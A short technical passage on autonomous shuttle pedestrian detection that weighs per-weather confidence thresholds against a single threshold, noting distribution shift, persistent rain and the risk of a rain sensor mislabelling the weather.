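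A simpler combination is to give the pedestrian detector a separate confidence threshold for each kind of weather. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains why a single threshold is risky. A statistical guarantee that holds for a mix of weather weakens when the weather in operation differs from that mix. Rain also lasts for minutes, so the next image is not a random draw from the mix. Separate thresholds avoid part of this problem but require a weather label for every image, which the shuttle's ODD monitor could supply from its rain sensor. If the sensor reports dry weather during a shower, the detector will apply the wrong threshold until the reading changes.
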